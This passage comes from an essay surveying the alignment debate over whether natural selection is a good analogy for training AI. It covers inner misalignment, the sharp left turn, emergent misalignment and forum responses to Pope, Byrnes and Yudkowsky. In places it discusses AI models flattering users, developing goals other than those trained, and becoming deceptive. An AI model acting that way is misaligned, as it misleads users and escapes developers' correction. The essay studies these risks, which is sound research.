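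The post also combines the older analogies. Gradient descent makes fine adjustments throughout a network, as learning does in a brain, and developers choose what to reward, as breeders do. Natural selection does neither. A person's reward circuitry, by contrast, is fixed and often rewards bad behaviour, since cheating and humiliating others can feel good. A modern model can also explain what its developers want from it, which no dog's genome could encode.

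*Selective breeding* accepts that understanding a goal isn't the same as having it, but argues that further training can connect the two. Its evidence comes from models that recognize when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently guide the person back. When models flatter such users instead, the paper attributes this to the training objective, because developers also reward models for being enjoyable to talk to.

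Yudkowsky and Soares had used the same flattery as their example of a squirrel-like urge. Both readings fit, since training that rewards flattery would also build a tendency to flatter, but they lead to different advice. If the reward is the problem, developers can change it, as Pope recommended for ice cream. If gradient descent tends to build crude urges even when the reward is well chosen, changing the reward won't be enough. A useful test would be to stop rewarding flattery and see whether any remains in situations unlike those in training.

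Transformer's *Book Review* objected that humans are far superior to other animals, yet keep monkeys around even when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. This objection concerns power more than training. The website's account of empathy suggests an answer, that people have feelings for animals because of a lucky feature of the primate brain. That explains why humans keep monkeys around, but it also makes the human treatment of animals a poor guide to how an AI would treat people, whether well or badly.

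### Whether to drop the analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from 2026, partly agrees with the book's conclusion but says people should stop arguing for it from evolution. It compares the analogy to estimating a war's casualties from those of earlier wars, which is sensible before the war starts. Once the war is under way, even a poor count of its casualties is better evidence than the average of other wars. In 2005 nobody had seen a general AI, so a broad comparison with evolution could reasonably contribute to a forecast, but researchers can now train models and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

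The post also objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, but concedes that treating fitness as a loss function easily fixes this, so the objection is weak on its own. Its more interesting point is about the word "gene", which biologists use both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of inheritance, whatever it is made of. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, organisms should pack spare copies of the genome into every cell, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Selection favours traits that spread, so parents who want children who resemble them want roughly what selection favours.

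This weakens the thought experiment in which parents replace their children's DNA with other molecular machinery. If the new machinery passed on the same traits, the parents would not have failed by the standard of inheritance, even though the DNA was gone. But the point about genes doesn't explain why so few men rush to donate sperm. A commenter who liked the point noted that people produce babies at a rate far above chance and far below the maximum. The commenter thought it was a matter of interpretation whether to call that aligned, but that an AI with the same relationship to its training signal would probably count as inner misaligned.

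Like *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, the post regards humans as at least somewhat aligned with their genes. Like Pope, it notes that evolution shapes a genome, which can't reliably specify an abstract goal in an adult's mind. It compares this with trying to align an AI only by choosing its architecture and training settings, which nobody proposes to do. It does accept that evolution shows a selection process *can* produce a mind with goals other than maximizing what it was selected for.

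The best answer in the comments was that the argument doesn't depend on evolution alone. If training adjusts a very large system until its loss is low, nobody can tell from the low loss how the system achieves it, so nobody can make strong predictions about its behaviour in new conditions without studying it further. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this general claim, perhaps the central one.

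A small calculation shows how much a training score can leave open. Suppose training omits 20 kinds of situation, and in each of them a model might behave well or badly. There are then

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible patterns of behaviour with exactly the same training loss. Only one of them is good throughout. But it would be wrong to conclude that the odds are a million to one against it, because training doesn't choose among the patterns at random. A model that behaves well in the first ten situations may be very likely to behave well in the eleventh.

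People can study actual models to find out which patterns training favours. Another commenter thought lifetime learning was a better comparison than evolution, since brains and networks both learn through many small local changes, but considered experiments on language models better than either. *Selective breeding* reaches much the same conclusion, citing *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. Neither human analogy would have led anyone to expect this, because people don't usually change character so completely after a few rewards.

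## Recurring examples and recorded changes of position

Both sides of this dispute have relied on mostly the same few examples for almost twenty years. This table lists the first use of each example in the main texts, but older uses may well exist in forum comments.

| Example | First use | Later uses | Reading by those who argue from evolution | Reading by critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | Yudkowsky, November 2007 | Yudkowsky, February 2023; Pope, March 2023; Byrnes, January 2025; Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | A taste outlived its purpose | People want what rewarded them |
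| Contraception | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 (choosing not to have children); Soares, June 2022 (condoms) | Cannell and Sotala, 2023; Byrnes, January 2025 | Understanding genetic fitness didn't make people want it | Selection had no way to instil that want (Pope), or people still have plenty of children (Cannell) |
| Sperm donation | Cannell and TekhneMakre, October 2023 | Byrnes, January 2025; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | People turn down cheap chances to spread their genes | Success belongs to the species, and a few donors do take the chance (Cannell) |
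| The Moon landing | Yudkowsky and Soares, June 2022 | Byrnes, January 2025, quoting both | Abilities went far beyond anything selection had tested | Generations of science had widened what people could learn (Pope) |
| The gap between humans and other apes | Yudkowsky, November 2008 | Arbital, about 2016; Christiano, 2018; Pope, April 2023; Kulveit, October 2023; Byrnes, January 2025 | A steady process produced a sudden leap | Selection wasn't aiming at that ability (Christiano), or culture released stored-up learning (Pope) |

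Sweet food, contraception and sperm donation concern the value question, and the other two examples concern the capability question. An undated wiki page called *Evolution* makes a similar division in its list of ways people use evolution in arguments about AI risk. It gives candy as an example of mesa-optimization and has a separate entry for chimpanzee and human intelligence. It also lists the use of evolution to argue that AGI is possible, which plays little part in this dispute.

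Contraception comes closest to being relevant to both questions, because people had to become clever enough to invent it. Soares discussed condoms and the Moon landing together in 2022, which made them look like parts of one argument, but a reader can accept his conclusion about condoms and still reject the one he drew from the Moon landing.

Critics read the value examples in two ways that are hard to combine. Pope accepts a "near-total misalignment" between human values and genetic fitness but thinks it was easy to predict from the way evolution works. In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell denies that there was much misalignment. Anyone persuaded by Pope that evolution provides no evidence about AI can't consistently be reassured by Cannell's population figures, which are also evidence from evolution.

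In his 2025 essay, Byrnes added an example that may prove more useful than sugar. He thinks people's most cherished values come from innate social drives, and that technology hasn't yet found a very effective way to satisfy those drives artificially. Puppies and social media do it a little, but AI companions might do it much better. He noted that Character.ai, which offers such companions, claimed to handle 20,000 queries a second, and he expected later versions to have charismatic faces and voices.

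Optimists often cite friendship and family love as human values that have lasted. They would lose some of their best evidence if many people came to prefer artificial friends to human ones, and that evidence would become stronger if most people kept their human friends. The shift to artificial friends is only a forecast for now, and Byrnes said that AGI worried him much more than virtual friends did.

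### Whether the comparison predicts anything else

Soares used ice cream again in a later post to argue that AIs will come to care about odd correlates of whatever their developers train them on. A reader replied, "I simply do not understand why people keep using this example." The reader wanted to know whether the comparison with evolution had ever predicted anything about neural networks apart from doom.

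Another commenter listed parallels between evolution and network training. A species adapted to one niche does badly outside it, much as a network can fit its training data too closely. Animals that move to a new environment lose structures they no longer need, and a network trained on a second task often loses skills from the first. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotics are present, and networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs generally do worse on other inputs.

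A critic thought such matches were too easy to find after the fact. The critic knew of no advance in deep learning that had come from studying evolution, whereas the brain had inspired several, including convolutional networks for images and the practice of replaying old experiences during training. The critic also noted that developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each training step) as training goes on, and knew of nothing similar in evolution. The reply was that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates, so a clever person might have predicted the smaller steps.

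That reply supports the critic's case, because the same fact about learning rates looked like a failure of the analogy until someone found a biological parallel, and nobody had made the prediction beforehand. But the test based on inspiration is also imperfect. The commenter with the list observed that researchers can publish a new network design but not a general fact about selection, so evolution could be a fair guide to general behaviour without helping engineers.

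A third participant argued that mutation and selection are closely related to gradient descent mathematically. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose offspring differ from a parent $\theta$ by small random changes $\delta$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and that each leaves descendants in proportion to $1 + f(\theta+\delta) - f(\theta)$, where $f$ measures fitness. To a first approximation, the average change that survives selection is

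$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,(\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\delta)\big] = \sigma^2\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

which is a small step straight up the slope. Gradient descent on a loss of $-f$ would move in the same direction. A sceptic doubted that the connection amounts to much more than two processes that both search locally and involve randomness. Even if the formula described real populations exactly, $\theta$ would still be a genome, so it has no bearing on Pope's objection that selection adjusts genomes rather than values.

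The participant who defended the mathematics began by calling evolution a "very excellent analogy" that people should use sparingly. By the end, this participant thought evolution and the brain were both useful comparisons that needed care, and that having both was better than having only one. The critic conceded that comparing networks to brains is often a bad idea too.

### Who changed, and what they changed

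In most of the recorded changes of position, people changed their minds about an argument rather than its conclusion.

LessWrong, the forum where much of this dispute took place, holds an annual review in which members reassess and vote on older posts. In the review of posts from 2023, one reader wrote that Pope's essay "caused me to no longer use the standard evolution analogies" in thinking about alignment. The reader now thinks more about the human reward system and how people come to value things that their genes can't specify.

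This is the clearest case of someone dropping the analogy because of a rebuttal, but it involves a single reader, whose comment doesn't include any new view about how dangerous AI is. The reader was also undecided about one of the supporting arguments. Gradient descent gives a network far more feedback than evolution gave the human reward system, but the reader reported "changing my mind on this every now and then" about whether that affects how the values turn out.

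Byrnes's opinion of the evolution analogy stayed much the same, though he can seem to have changed sides because he argued against it in 2021 and told a cautionary tale about human origins in 2025. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he rejected it as a forecast of how people would build AGI, and already expected "very difficult inner alignment problems" under either of the scenarios he compared. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he agreed with Pope about how much evolution differs from the likely training of AGI, and said he was "not wild about the evolution analogy". His 2025 story about Ev treats human lifetimes as the training.

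Byrnes told a shorter version of the Ev story in a comment on the Soares post about ice cream. He considered it plausible that AIs would care about odd correlates of their training signal, at least for the kinds of AI he expected, but he didn't find evolution useful for showing this. He used the story to offer an argument from lifetime learning to readers who felt the same.

In 2025 he allowed evolution a limited role, as an example or existence proof for true claims about learning algorithms in general. Pope had rejected even that use, at least for forecasting how fast AI will develop.

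Byrnes may have come to expect a slightly slower takeoff. In the comments under Pope's essay, he suggested that progress could take off quickly once somebody got a general system to learn by itself reliably, and cited AlphaZero, which he said learned in days rather than years. By 2025 he would bet on something "more gradual than literally a single run" of training. But he thought the transition might last only a couple of years and expected people to waste them. His earlier comment described a fast takeoff only as a possibility, so this isn't a clear reversal.

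Pope became firmer in his view of evolution and less attached to lifetime learning as the alternative. In 2022 he gave human learning more weight than any other evidence, but he later shifted some of that weight to results from machine learning. In a footnote to his April 2023 essay, he explained that he didn't consider lifetime learning especially informative, and that being more informative than evolution was "such a stupidly low bar". This is consistent with his 2022 weighting, since the strongest source in a weak body of evidence is still weak. But after 2023, readers had less reason to think he was replacing one trusted analogy with another. By then he was sceptical by default of any evolutionary analogy about alignment.

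In 2024, Turner raised his estimate of the chance that genes can locate learned concepts by a factor of ten, the largest change that anyone in the dispute has quantified. A commenter on Pope's essay likewise suggested that the genome plausibly encodes some high-level concepts, such as that of a snake. If such encoding is common, evolution influenced what people want more directly than shard theory assumed. However, Turner was revising one premise, and there is no documented change in his opinion of the evolution analogy itself.

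*The Evolution Argument Sucks* doesn't record a change of position either, since it attacks the argument but partly accepts its conclusion. A commenter there attributed the analogy's appeal to grammar, saying that human languages make it awkward to describe an impersonal force without treating it as an agent.

### The 2024 question about Yudkowsky's replies

In July 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether Yudkowsky had ever publicly and satisfactorily answered the attempted rebuttals, linking to Pope's essay, the essay by Pope and Belrose, and Christiano's list of disagreements. After a week of searching, the user had found only one relevant post by Yudkowsky on X, in which he seemed to switch to discussing what happens after a model's main training.

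The user, who said they might have misunderstood the rebuttals, took them to mean that gradient descent controls a network too closely for a sharp left turn to happen in the near term. On this reading, one might happen only when an AI was vastly superhuman, so people could use somewhat weaker models, before those became deceptive, to help solve the problem in time.

Nobody cited a written reply by Yudkowsky to the essays. One person pointed to about a minute of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel and said that whether he had answered "satisfactorily" was pretty subjective. Another hadn't seen an answer from him and gave their own objections to Pope and Belrose, guessing that Yudkowsky would agree with many of them. One objection was that developers can look at every neuron in a network but have little idea what the neurons are doing.

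A third answer, like the interview, drew on how little information fits in a genome. As the respondent understood Yudkowsky, gradient descent may prefer simple solutions less strongly than evolution did, which could make an AI's goals carry over to new situations even less well. The respondent wasn't convinced, because neural network training has plenty of other sources of simplicity.

That person also rejected the plan to use weaker models for alignment work, arguing that language models already beat people at predicting the next word and that this doesn't help. In their view, a useful model would have to beat people at science and engineering in general, and by then its circumstances would have changed enough to expose any bad goals it had. This is a reasonable worry about handing over the whole problem, but it is less convincing about narrower tasks, such as checking calculations or writing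 test code, which don't require a model to outdo people at everything.

Some stretches of DNA persist because they copy themselves, whether or not they help the organism. A fourth person suggested looking for something similar in a network's weights, since finding it would suggest that gradient descent has less control than its defenders think. The person doubted that researchers would find it in a network trained on a fixed set of data, but expected more surprises from reinforcement learning, which rewards any strategy that scores well.

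Readers had already disagreed about whether Yudkowsky owed Pope an answer. One argued that long exchanges with Christiano, Ngo and Shah hadn't persuaded Yudkowsky, so another critic was unlikely to. Another thought he was ignoring contrary evidence and blamed confirmation bias. Past debates are a fair reason for a busy person to decline a new one, but they don't resolve Pope's points about separate training runs and stored-up learning, which those earlier critics hadn't made in the same form.

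Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in September 2025, in the online supplement to his book with Soares. They agreed that gradient descent differs from natural selection but made a new argument for the old conclusion, that the differences were a reason to expect worse outcomes. His use of evolution has changed a good deal since 2001, when he cited it mainly to explain why an AI needn't have human vices. There is no documented statement in which he withdraws the later analogy.

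No change of position by Soares or Hubinger is on record either. Soares conceded in 2022 that people can foresee problems that natural selection couldn't, and he went on using the food example. Hubinger and his colleagues had less to retract, because they had offered the comparison cautiously in 2019.
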